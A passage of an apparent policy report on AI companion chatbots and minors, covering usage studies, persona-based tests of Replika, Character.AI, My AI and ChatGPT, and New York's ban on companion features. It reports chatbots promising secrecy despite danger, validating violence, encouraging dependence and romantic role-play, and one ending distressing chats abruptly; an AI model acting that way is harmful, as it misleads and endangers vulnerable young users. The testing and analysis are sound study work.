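
These figures don't mean that 15% of children engaged in sexual role-play. The typical child used AI on only four days, while some used it on more than 200, so a small number of heavy users could account for many of the sexual conversations. Parents who buy monitoring software may already be worried about their children. The keyboard recorded only what the child typed, so nobody knows whether the chatbots encouraged the role-play or refused, and the researchers didn't measure the children's well-being. Still, the study undermines the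 assumption that younger children mostly use chatbots innocently and that sexual content becomes an issue only in the later teens.

### Tests by researchers posing as users

Researchers can pose as vulnerable users to see how a chatbot responds. Common Sense Media and a Stanford University laboratory spent four months testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. They concluded that teenagers should not use these chatbots for mental health advice or emotional support, according to *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025).

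For the BEUC report, testers tried three services between December 2025 and January 2026. They invented a plausible user for each service. Mark wanted a girlfriend, Maya wanted advice about her mental health and a violent relationship, and Anna was a minor. The conversations lasted about half an hour and had no fixed script.

| | Replika | Character.AI | Snapchat's My AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented user | Mark | Maya | Anna |
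| Minimum age | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| When a tester gave too low an age at sign-up | Blocked that email address | Accepted a higher age after one more step | Accepted a higher age immediately |
| When a user hinted at being younger | Asked the user to confirm being over 18 | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Romance | Often started it, even when set to "friend" | None from the "therapist" character | Refused |
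| Suicidal thoughts | Sent helpline numbers | Made no emergency referral | Offered crisis resources |

Some of the worst results came from Character.AI's "therapist". It assured Maya it would keep her secrets, even when she described serious danger, and it responded with no more urgency when she mentioned a child in a violent home. Replika at first pushed back when Mark talked about violence, but after the relationship became romantic, it validated his feelings when he said he sometimes wanted to beat women.

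Each invented user tried only one service, so the tests can't show how Replika or Character.AI would have treated Anna. The sign-up results suggest that a 13-year-old could get into Character.AI by lying about his age, and the service might then treat him much as it treated Maya. Tests like these can show that something happens, which matters if a company says its safeguards prevent it, but they can't show how often, since a chatbot may answer differently the next time and companies update their models.

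My AI did well with Anna, repeatedly referring her to trusted adults. But it was so cautious that it sometimes ended distressing conversations abruptly, which a boy like Ravi, whose classmates already ignore him, might take as another rejection. Snap also puts My AI at the top of a user's list of friends and uses what people tell the chatbot to improve its AI and target advertising. A company can use a child's confidences more for its own benefit than the child's, even if its chatbot refuses every romantic advance.

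### Evidence that chatbots help

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed adolescents and young adults about using chatbots for mental health advice. According to ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users*, 19.1% had done so, and almost 92% of these users considered the advice helpful.

Users' survey reports that a chatbot helped them are weak evidence that their mental health improved. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and people often like being told they were right. Someone who found a chatbot useless would probably stop using it and so be missing from a survey of users. Still, feeling better on a bad evening is a benefit, even if a clinical score is unchanged a month later.

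Nearly two-thirds of the users in McBain and colleagues' survey had told nobody about their use. Some young people use chatbots because they are private. In interviews for Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026), young people said that a chatbot wouldn't judge them or use their secrets against them, and one teenage girl asked it questions about her body that she didn't want to ask a person. Privacy also means that no adult will notice if the chatbot gives bad advice.

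Some teenagers have few sources of support. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and her co-authors, two of them high school students, argue that chatbots may offer useful information and guidance to teenagers who are disabled or LGBTQIA+, live in rural areas, or have little access to counselling. Their article, described in Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), discusses likely effects but does not measure them. Their argument is plausible when it comes to information. A gay 15-year-old in a small town can learn from a chatbot that other people have felt as he does, and he doesn't need a lasting relationship with it to do so.

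Practising social skills is probably the most promising benefit for Ravi. The Common Sense Media survey showed that many children already practise conversations with AI, but it did not show that this works. A better test would randomly assign shy children to rehearse with a chatbot and then count how often they talked to classmates.

The children who could gain the most from a warm chatbot may also be the most at risk. In Kim, Xie and Yang's study, adolescents who preferred the warmer chatbot tended to have poorer family relationships, so a rule barring vulnerable children from warm chatbots would also exclude many of those who most want them.

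### Whether companions displace friendships

Critics fear that even a kind chatbot may crowd out friends. Adolescents learn to handle conflict by having conflicts. A boy who argues with a friend and has to see him on Monday must work out how to apologise, but if a chatbot tells him he was right, he may never try. Ha and her co-authors call this "relational displacement". They also worry that teenagers will come to expect the same constant agreement from friends and partners. Susana Ortega, one of the student authors, said that a person who is always fully satisfied never experiences obstacles to learn from.

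The best experimental support for displacement comes from a study that was not about minors and whose participants mostly weren't looking for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others (by 0.10 on the researchers' standardised scale) and spent more time with people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they could use AI again. Some had asked other people for help they would normally have sought from ChatGPT.

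Because participants were randomly assigned to stop using AI, the study is good evidence that stopping caused the change. It also suggests that AI can begin to displace contact with other people through homework. Teenagers who spoke to the Arizona researchers described asking AI about an assignment instead of messaging a classmate. When Leah asked a chatbot about chemistry in September, she may have lost a reason to talk to someone in her class, even before she had confided anything to the chatbot.

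Other studies that didn't focus on minors have mixed results:

- *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people.
- In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, which followed more than 2,000 adults for a year, social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader measure of social connection.
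- *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships.
- Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks and found no significant differences in loneliness or time spent with others. They were comparing ways of using a chatbot, so their result doesn't show that using one is harmless.

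NPR's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) reports that 80% of teenagers in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey prioritised human friendships over AI. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, but 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most companion users must have had a close friend too. Companion users were lonelier on average, and Gallup could not tell why.

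Knowing that a teenager has a friend doesn't tell us how much time they spend together or whether they ever settle an argument. None of these studies measured how well adolescents handle conflict, which is what the displacement claim is about. Ha is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study that may come closer to measuring this, because it will follow the relationships themselves.

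A chatbot's effect on a minor depends largely on what it replaces. In the Gallup survey, six in ten young people said they often or always scroll through online content when they are lonely. If Ravi stopped talking to his chatbot at ten at night, he would probably watch short videos, since he has nobody to call. Another 13-year-old might call a friend. The same hour with a chatbot could therefore lead that child to lose a friendship but deprive Ravi of almost nothing. A study that averaged the two cases would show a small effect that was inaccurate for both children.

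### Who should do the weighing

A doctor or judge can learn about a particular child's circumstances, but a company usually sets one rule for millions of children without knowing each one's situation. A rule that is good for most of them can be terrible for a few.

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a company wants its chatbot to message its million users aged 13 to 15 every evening and ask how their day went. The messages would slightly cheer up 900,000 of them, make no difference to 99,000, and draw 1,000 into a dependence so severe that they stop sleeping properly and drop their friends. If each slight benefit counts as one point, whether the messages do more good than harm depends on how many points we subtract for each severe harm.

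| Rule | Slightly helped | Severely harmed | Total if a severe harm counts as 500 | Total if a severe harm counts as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message everyone | 900,000 | 1,000 | +400,000 | −100,000 |
| Message everyone except 50,000 users who show warning signs | About 855,000 | 500 | About +605,000 | About +355,000 |
| Message nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second rule assumes that the warning signs identify half of the children who would come to harm. Of every 100 users the company excluded, 99 would not have come to harm, but each of them would miss only a slightly nicer evening. Screening therefore improves the result under either set of weights, although it requires the company to analyse children's messages for warning signs.

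Some people would reject the calculation because no number of slightly nicer evenings can make up for ruining a child's year. Adults accept trades of this general kind when they let children play rugby or swim in the sea, but those activities give children more than a slight lift in mood, and parents can see the danger. The parents of the 1,000 children could not know that their child was one of them.

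An ordinary trial could easily miss the problem. If researchers gave the feature to 1,000 children, they would expect one severe case, and there is about a 37% chance that they would see none. The average child would seem to benefit. If a severe case did appear, researchers could hardly distinguish it from the crises that some teenagers have anyway. The small average effects in the studies above are therefore compatible with severe harm to a few children, which is the kind of harm alleged in the Setzer and Raine cases.

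Diekema's principle leads to an odd result here. Each child's risk of serious harm is one in a thousand, which a doctor might not call significant, yet it is almost certain that the company will seriously harm about a thousand children. Since the company is deciding for all the children, it should be accountable for the harm to those thousand.

The company has the data to estimate these numbers, but it gains from every extra conversation, so it should not choose the weights. A regulator has less to gain but can't judge the risk unless the company shares what it knows, including cases in which children came to harm. General Comment 14 would have legislators assess such effects in advance and listen to children, who may care more or less about the nightly message than adults expect. Parents and doctors could then be stricter or more lenient with a particular child, as Emily's doctors can be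 with her.

In *We built AI friends but forgot the safeguards*, Blashki (2025), a family doctor, would limit access for under-18s until companies prove that their products are safe. Diekema's principle would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to intervene. While the evidence is incomplete, the better choice probably depends on how much children would lose by waiting. If the company let Ravi set his own evening reminder, he could have most of the benefit without a chatbot that pursues him, so there is little reason to find out whether such a chatbot is safe by exposing a thousand children to it. A boy with no one else to talk to would lose much more if all comfort were taken away.

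## Banning companion features for everyone under 18

New York's legislature passed S9051B without waiting for better evidence, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. The law bars companies from giving anyone under 18 a chatbot that acts like a friend, a partner or a person. The ban applies even if the child or a parent agrees, so nobody has to assess the child's competence. California's Adam's Law lets a parent turn on persistent memory, but New York's law has no such exception. It also voids any contract term that waives a company's liability.

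### The twelve "unsafe" features

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), the text that Hochul signed, covers any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This seems to include Leah's homework assistant as well as Replika, though no court has yet applied the definition to a product. Companies may not offer minors a chatbot with design features that:

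1. suggest that it is a human or living character, or that it has human emotions;
2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
3. present its personal opinions or make emotional appeals;
4. flatter the user or engage in sycophancy;
5. raise the user's emotions without being asked;
6. use health or other personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session;
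7. deceive minors about its being a machine without feelings;
8. simulate companionship or deceive minors in some other way that the attorney general identifies in regulations;
9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or the abuse or unlawful use of drugs or alcohol;
10. encourage secrecy, isolation, or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults;
11. put engagement ahead of the chatbot's own safety guardrails;
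12. produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

Few people would defend a chatbot that promotes self-harm or tells a child to keep secrets. The rules on emotions, relationships, opinions, flattery and memory go much further, because they cover features that many young users like and that often do no harm. Brinsa (2026) reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the bill's sponsor explained the concern behind these rules in a memo. It described chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave, which makes the users feel guilty and keeps them talking.

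The memory rule is stricter than the twelve-hour limit suggests. If Leah tells the assistant about her father at nine o'clock, closes the app and comes back ten minutes later, she has probably begun a new session, in which the assistant can't use what she told it. The twelve-hour limit matters only if she keeps one session open that long. The law does not define a session, so it is unclear whether reopening an old conversation starts a new session.

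The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would also have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". Legislators dropped that rule but tightened the one on flattery. The January draft prohibited only replies that put flattery ahead of the user's safety, while the final law prohibits all flattery.

### A warm reply, phrase by phrase

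Suppose Leah tells the assistant that she sat with a new group at lunch. The table shows how the law would probably treat some possible replies.

| Reply | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so proud of you." | No | It suggests that the chatbot has feelings and a personal relationship with her. It may also be flattery. |
| "I care about how this goes." | No | It claims an emotion and implies a relationship. |
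| "I think your old friends treated you badly." | No | It is a personal opinion, and possibly sycophancy, since the chatbot has heard only her side. |
| "Are you still upset about your dad?" | No | She did not bring him up tonight, and the chatbot is using something from an earlier session. |
| "Sitting with new people can be hard, and you did it." | Probably | It responds to what she wrote and claims no feelings. |
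| "What did you all talk about?" | Yes | It is a question, but not about her emotions. |

A company could therefore keep offering a supportive chatbot if it talked much like the transparent one in Kim, Xie and Yang's study, although most of the adolescents in the study preferred the relational style.

Follow-up questions like the one in the table's last reply helped turn Leah's homework assistant into a companion, and most of them would still be lawful. The law also doesn't limit how long or how late at night she can use the chatbot. Although it would never claim to be attached to her, she could keep confiding in it every evening and become attached to it.

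The ban would probably make some harmless uses unlawful. A chatbot that played a waiter in Paris for a boy learning French would be presenting itself as a fictional human. A girl with dyslexia might have to explain at the start of every session that she needs short sentences, because the chatbot might not be allowed to remember her dyslexia, which is arguably health information and certainly personal.

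The most worrying gap is that the memory rule has no exception for safety. If a boy writes on Monday that he has collected pills and on Tuesday only says goodbye, a chatbot that connected the two messages would be using health information from an earlier session. An older New York law, which the new one leaves in force, requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A company could argue that a separate safety system that alerts its staff is not a feature of the chatbot, and a court would probably be sympathetic. It would be better for the legislature to add an exception, as California's did.

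### The age check

A company may provide the twelve features only if it has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a minor and does not actually know otherwise. If the company has not checked a user's age, it must therefore withhold the features, as it would for a minor.

Until more detailed regulations apply, a company can accept a user's statement that they are under 18, but it must check any claim to be an adult. It must offer more than one way to verify age, including at least one that either doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. The company must delete the information it collects for age verification immediately after the attempt, except for anything another law requires it to keep, and may not use the information for any other purpose.

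A company that removed companion features for everyone would not have to check users' ages, which might suit a homework service. A company that sells AI romance to adults would have to check, and how often it got a user's age wrong would depend on the method it used.

If a 16-year-old passes a permitted age check, the company has complied as long as it doesn't know her real age. But she might later tell the chatbot that her 17th birthday is on Saturday. The law does not define "actual knowledge," and it is hard to say whether a company knows her age if only its software has received the message. If that doesn't count as knowledge, a company would have a reason not to look for such messages.

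### Exemptions and penalties

The law exempts systems that businesses use internally. It also exempts chatbots that provide only customer service, or only "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", if they cannot respond on other topics. A bank's chatbot that can discuss only accounts is exempt. A chemistry tutor that can discuss only chemistry might be, if tutoring counts as research or technical assistance. Leah's assistant is not exempt, because she can also talk to it about her friends.

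Only the attorney general can enforce the law. A court can impose a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, award damages, take the company's profits from the violation, and order it to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on that data. The January draft would also have let injured users sue for punitive damages and required courts to presume that a chatbot that encouraged self-harm had contributed to the injury. The final law gives families no new right to sue, so it would not have helped the Raines bring their case.

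The law does not define a single violation. If a company's chatbot sent 2 million replies a day to minors in New York, and one reply in 10,000 contained a forbidden phrase, 200 replies a day would break the rule. If each were a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $5 million a day.

A company would answer that the law prohibits design features and that an occasional "I'm proud of you" is a mistake rather than a feature. The attorney general could reply that the law applies to features that generate such words "at any point". Most other state laws avoid this problem by requiring only reasonable measures.

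The problem may be common. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) explains that a robot seems human mainly because someone gave it a face or gestures, but a chatbot does because it has learned from human language. Developers may not intend this and may be unable to control it fully.

### When the ban takes effect

The ban starts on 1 January 2027, according to the law. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* give the same date. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave the only conflicting date, 1 June 2027, which Bot Mutiny could not reconcile with the law.

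The June date could reflect a planned change. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) notes that the governor can use "chapter amendments", changes the legislature makes to a law after she has signed it. Unless the legislature passes one, the legal date is 1 January.

The ban takes effect on New Year's Day, about nine weeks after the signing. A 15-year-old who has talked to an affectionate companion all year could find that day that it no longer remembers her or says it cares. The law does not require companies to warn young users, although a warning would be easy to give and some users have grieved after smaller changes.

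### Bans and limits elsewhere

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All of the laws require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. All except Rhode Island's and New York's older law add protections for minors, usually by requiring reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and dependency. Nine of the twelve take effect in 2027.

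Connecticut's law is the closest to a ban. Much like the California bill that Newsom vetoed, it forbids a company from offering minors a chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. New York prohibits companion features for minors but lets companies keep offering them the chatbot.

A federal bill, the GUARD Act, would go further than New York's law. The version Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025 would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify every user's age. The CHATBOT Act, introduced six months later, relies mainly on parents. Congress had not enacted either bill when Hochul signed New York's law, and LaCasse describes the states as acting in place of the federal government.

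Australia regulates mainly what a chatbot can produce, and its online safety code has few explicit rules about the relationship between a chatbot and its user. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) explains that the code requires companies to assess the risk that their systems will generate pornography, self-harm material or instructions for violence. Companies must check users' ages if the risk is high, but can reduce the risk instead if it is medium. They must also handle complaints and report to the regulator every year, and they face penalties of up to A$49.9 million.

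The European Union's AI Act bans seriously harmful manipulation of children, but otherwise it mainly requires companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Teo and colleagues think the act fits companion chatbots badly, partly because it assumes a company can identify vulnerable people in advance. A user may become vulnerable only through months of conversation. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with a parent's consent.

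These differences show up even in a single sentence.

| Place | May a chatbot tell a 15-year-old "I'm proud of you"? |
|---|---|
| New York, from January 2027 | No |
| California, from July 2027 | The company must take reasonable measures to prevent it if it amounts to a claim of emotion |
| Australia | Yes, since the code is about harmful content |
| European Union | Yes, if the child knows it is an AI, unless the company is manipulating the child and causing significant harm |

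### The case for one fixed line

Under a uniform ban, neither a company with a stake in the answer nor anyone else has to judge whether a particular child is mature enough for companion features. The ban places the whole duty on the stronger party, as the law does with sex between teachers and pupils.

The ban also protects children equally, whether they are in foster care or have a parent who studies every chatbot setting. This matters because few parents seem to use the controls that companies already offer. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that supported the bill, reports that more than 300 mental health practitioners in New York endorsed it.

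Leaving parents out would also spare Daniel, the gay 15-year-old who is afraid of his father, from having to link an account or explain to his father why he wants one. But nobody could turn on memory for him either, so he would have to start again every night until he turned 18.

The ban also fits the earlier distinction between what a child does and what a company does to her. Leah could still write about her parents' quarrels, but the company could not respond with simulated affection or reuse what she confided, and her consent to both was already doubtful.

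Certainty is a weaker argument for this law because it is much harder to tell when encouragement becomes flattery than when a person turns 18. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", as ABC News reports. The attorney general can write regulations to clarify this, but does not have to.

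### A 17-year-old and a 7-year-old

The most natural objection to the law is that it treats all minors alike. A 17-year-old preparing for a university interview might want a chatbot to play a sceptical professor and give its blunt opinion of her answers. The law forbids this for the same reasons that it forbids a chatbot from telling a 7-year-old that it is his best friend. She can use the chatbot this way only once she has turned 18 and proved her age.

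In a letter asking Hochul to veto the bill, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, compared a 16-year-old researching a school project with a 7-year-old playing video games. It proposed protecting only children under 13, to match COPPA, a law about data collection. That cutoff would have excluded both Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. The research example is also only partly relevant, since the ban mostly concerns how a chatbot relates to a user and only partly the information it can provide.

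The objection would be stronger if it relied on the evidence about development. Icenogle and colleagues propose an age threshold of 16 for decisions made calmly and 18 or later for emotional ones. This gives some support to New York's age limit for simulated affection, but much less to stopping a 17-year-old from asking a chatbot for its opinion of her essay.

The Convention on the Rights of the Child also supports judging each feature separately, since a government should be able to explain why it treats a 17-year-old like a 7-year-old. That is easy to explain if the rule stops a chatbot from engaging in sexual role-play or encouraging secrecy, but not if it stops the chatbot from remembering that a user has dyslexia.

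### Useful tools and unregulated ones

Businesses also predicted that children would lose useful tools. Their most detailed objections are in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from the Business Council of New York State, an employers' group. The group was responding to an earlier version of the bill. Legislators later removed some of the provisions it opposed, including the ban on "I" and the provision allowing private lawsuits, and added the exemption for research and technical assistance.

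Other complaints still apply, including that the law has no general exemption for education. The Business Council gives the example of an AI tutor that tells a pupil, "I think you did a great job on that answer," which is an opinion and perhaps flattery. It argues that poorer pupils who use AI in place of a private tutor would lose the most. CCIA makes a similar point about special education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate learners.

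A tutor could usually say "That answer is correct" instead, so companies should be able to keep most of the educational benefit. But a pupil who has failed at fractions for three years may need more encouragement than that. Companies might also find it cheaper to exclude minors, as Character.AI did with its open-ended chats, than to rewrite their chatbots and risk penalties for every mistake.

CCIA warns that a ban would push young people to foreign or underground services with no safeguards. This seems likely for some, though CCIA offers no evidence of how many. New York's law applies to foreign companies that serve users in the state, but collecting a penalty from an anonymous developer abroad would be difficult. This risk is a reason to keep lawful chatbots good enough that most teenagers continue to use them.

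### Age checks for adults

Adults who want a chatbot with opinions must prove they are adults, and the Business Council objects that this makes companies collect sensitive information about everyone. It also sees a contradiction between requiring these checks and defining a covered minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. But the two rules can work together. The company must check every user who gets the features, and after a proper check it is liable only if it knows the check was wrong.

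ITIF proposes a "child flag" to avoid checking every user's age. Device makers would have to let parents mark a phone as a child's during setup, and apps that serve age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content on flagged phones. Adults would not have to do anything, and chatbot companies would collect no extra information.

New York's law makes companies treat users of unknown age as children, so an adult who won't prove his age loses some features. Under ITIF's proposal, companies would treat those users as adults, and a child whose parents never set the flag would lose all the protection. Giving an adult a less affectionate chatbot does some harm, but usually less than giving a 13-year-old a romantic one. The flag would still be a useful addition, because attentive parents could identify their child as a minor without sending anyone a document.

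### Free speech and litigation

The Business Council also raised constitutional concerns. The First Amendment protects speech to minors as well as adults. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It held that a state could not create a new category of unprotected speech just because the audience was children. But in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court let Texas require age checks on pornographic websites, since states may keep sexual material from minors even if this burdens adults.

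New York's rule on sexually explicit material is close to the Texas law, but its rule on opinions looks more like the video game law. A chatbot's opinion of a poem is neither sexual nor dangerous, and the state would find it hard to show that it needs to keep that opinion from a 17-year-old.

The state could reply that it is regulating the design of a product. A company whose chatbot tells a child that it loves her is making a false claim about its product, and the First Amendment gives deceptive commercial claims little protection. This argument works well for simulated emotions and relationships, but not for an opinion that doesn't deceive anyone.

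Courts have also not definitively decided whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's case declined to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech. The case later settled, so it will not produce a fuller answer.

Bot Mutiny found no court decision or enforcement action under the New York law as of 30 October. The law directs courts to treat its parts as separate, so a court could strike down the rule on opinions and leave the rule on claiming human emotions in place.

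### A general duty of care

Fraser and colleagues think that "locks" (age limits that keep people out) and "blocks" (measures that stop a chatbot from producing harmful content) are necessary but insufficient. They studied New York's older law, California's first law, the Australian code and OpenAI's rules, and concluded that regulators should also address unhealthy relationships and make companies more accountable. S9051B does more about relationships than the laws they examined, but it protects only minors and those adults whose age a company hasn't checked.

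Some argue that vulnerability depends on a person's situation as well as age. A 19-year-old student who has just moved to a new city may be lonelier than she was at 17. Once she has proved her age, New York's new law lets a company give her all twelve features it restricts for minors, including the use of guilt to keep her talking. The rule against promoting self-harm no longer protects her either, although other laws might.

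They propose a general duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in their users' best interests. This could cover conduct that no list anticipates. If Leah's assistant asked her cheerful, unemotional questions until three every morning, it might not break any of New York's twelve rules, but a company that noticed and did nothing would probably breach a duty of care.

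Companies would object that they could not know in advance what the duty required. Fraser and colleagues expect this objection and describe how the same pressure led Britain to turn a proposed general duty into fairly specific rules. They want regulators and companies to develop guidance together, but following it would not by itself prove that a company had met its duty.

A duty of care also tends to work slowly. A court might take years to decide whether a company acted reasonably, and a 13-year-old would be an adult by then. Fixed prohibitions are better for things a company has no good reason to do to any child, such as sexual role-play, encouraging secrecy or having the AI pretend to be hurt when the child leaves. Memory, opinions and characters help some young people and harm others, so a duty to act in the user's interests suits them better. It would let a company remember a girl's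 dyslexia but not use her loneliness to keep her online.

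## Adjusting a chatbot's behaviour to the user's age

A company could also vary its rules by age, giving a 17-year-old more freedom than a 10-year-old. This fits the principle in the Convention on the Rights of the Child that adults should step back as a child's abilities grow. In practice, the company has to know roughly how old each user is and make a language model behave differently for users of different ages.

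### How an age becomes a reply

The company first estimates the user's age from the birth date she gave at sign-up, her behaviour, or a check of her face or documents. Software then places her account in an age group, which determines settings such as whether memory is on. When she writes a message, the model receives extra instructions for that group, and separate programs called classifiers look for content the group shouldn't see. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes OpenAI's version for teenagers as a collection of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features added to the ordinary model.

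Any of these steps can fail while the others work. Testers using accounts registered to 19-year-olds told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes stated that age in its replies, but the accounts stayed in adult mode. Common Sense Media points out that a parent who saw such a reply might wrongly conclude that the protections for teenagers were on.

### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be clear about what they can expect. Under the principles, the models should avoid immersive romantic role-play and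 first-person intimacy with teenagers, according to Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide*.

OpenAI tightened these rules when it launched a separate mode for teenagers in August 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) says ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The updated Model Spec also tells it to take extra care not to call itself a user's friend unprompted. As written, these rules are close to the transparent style in Kim, Xie and Yang's study, in which most of the adolescents preferred the relational style.

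Some settings are harder to reconcile with these rules. Memory was on by default in the teenage accounts that Common Sense Media tested, and OpenAI can use teenagers' conversations to train its models unless they or their parents opt out. Teenagers can also make the chatbot's tone warmer and more enthusiastic, as Common Sense Media noted soon after the launch. A chatbot can sound warm without claiming to have feelings, but warmth is the part of the relational style that a lonely user would probably increase.

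OpenAI gives teenagers' choices less prominence than adults'. Its comparison chart, *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, says the model's instructions for adults balance safety, helpfulness and "user autonomy". The entry for teenagers adds safeguards but doesn't mention autonomy. The omission may mean little in a one-page chart, but it fits the commitment to put safety first.

OpenAI has one mode for everyone from 13 to 17. In December the American Psychological Association, which had reviewed a draft of the principles, encouraged developers to be more protective of younger users. OpenAI published that advice in its announcement but did not adopt different rules for younger teenagers. When Common Sense Media compared accounts registered to 13- and 17-year-olds, it detected no meaningful difference in the language, complexity or topics of the replies.

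A single mode can suit younger teenagers badly even if its rules are sensible. The testers sent the same mental health messages before and after the launch. The later replies were about half as long, but their average reading level rose from roughly US eighth grade to tenth grade, when most pupils are 15 or 16. In one reply, the chatbot wrote that a symptom "needs prompt in-person assessment", which a 13-year-old may not realise means she should see a doctor today.

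### How well the rules work

Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 messages, about half of them before the August launch. ChatGPT refused requests for romantic or sexual role-play before and after the launch. But when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as if it were the tester's partner. The filter apparently detected requests for romance more easily than conversations that assumed a romance already existed.

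The rules on friendship seem to have changed little. The testers sent 168 messages about growing up and relationships from a 13-year-old's account and a 17-year-old's, and most of the replies after the launch were functionally identical to the earlier ones. When one tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, ChatGPT acknowledged the friends' concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when a tester described a risk from another person, such as an aggressive brother, but rarely did so when the possible problem was the tester's attachment to ChatGPT.

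Common Sense Media, which campaigns for stricter rules, applied a strict standard here, counting phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm glad you told me" as implying feelings. Many people, especially when upset, would find a chatbot cold if it avoided all such phrases. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new mode. Even so, telling a teenager that she doesn't need to stop is hard to reconcile with a rule against encouraging dependence.

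### Google, Meta and Anthropic

Google admits the youngest users. In 2025 it began offering its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts through Family Link, and it has a separate version for teenagers. Google therefore treats younger and older minors differently, but it draws the line at 13, the age at which American data law stops requiring a parent's consent.

Meta's internal guidelines once reportedly allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after a news agency asked about them in August 2025. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version, but they could still use its general assistant. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those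 involving chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

Instagram also has a boundary at 16, the age California's Adam's Law uses for some of its rules. Since 2024, teenagers under 16 have needed a parent's permission to loosen many of their account's safety settings, while most 16- and 17-year-olds could change them alone. But Instagram's boundary doesn't make a chatbot talk differently to a 15-year-old and a 17-year-old.

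Anthropic set a minimum age of 18 for its own Claude apps instead of adjusting the chatbot's behaviour for minors. Since 2024 it has let other companies build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards. A teenager might therefore use Claude through a tutoring app whose developer chose the rules for each age. Companies that exclude minors still need to estimate users' ages, because some minors will claim to be adults.

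### The Children's Code age bands

The British Children's Code, which the data protection regulator published in 2020, contains one of the most detailed official schemes for adjusting a service to a child's age. It divides childhood into five bands and suggests how a service should respond when a child tries to loosen a privacy setting.

| Age | The Code's name for the stage | What the service should tell the child |
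|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Pre-literate and early literacy | Leave the setting alone or get help from a parent |
| 6–9 | Core primary school years | The same, with a simple explanation |
| 10–12 | Transition years | What would change, and to get an adult's help before changing it |
| 13–15 | Early teens | What would change, and to ask an adult if unsure |
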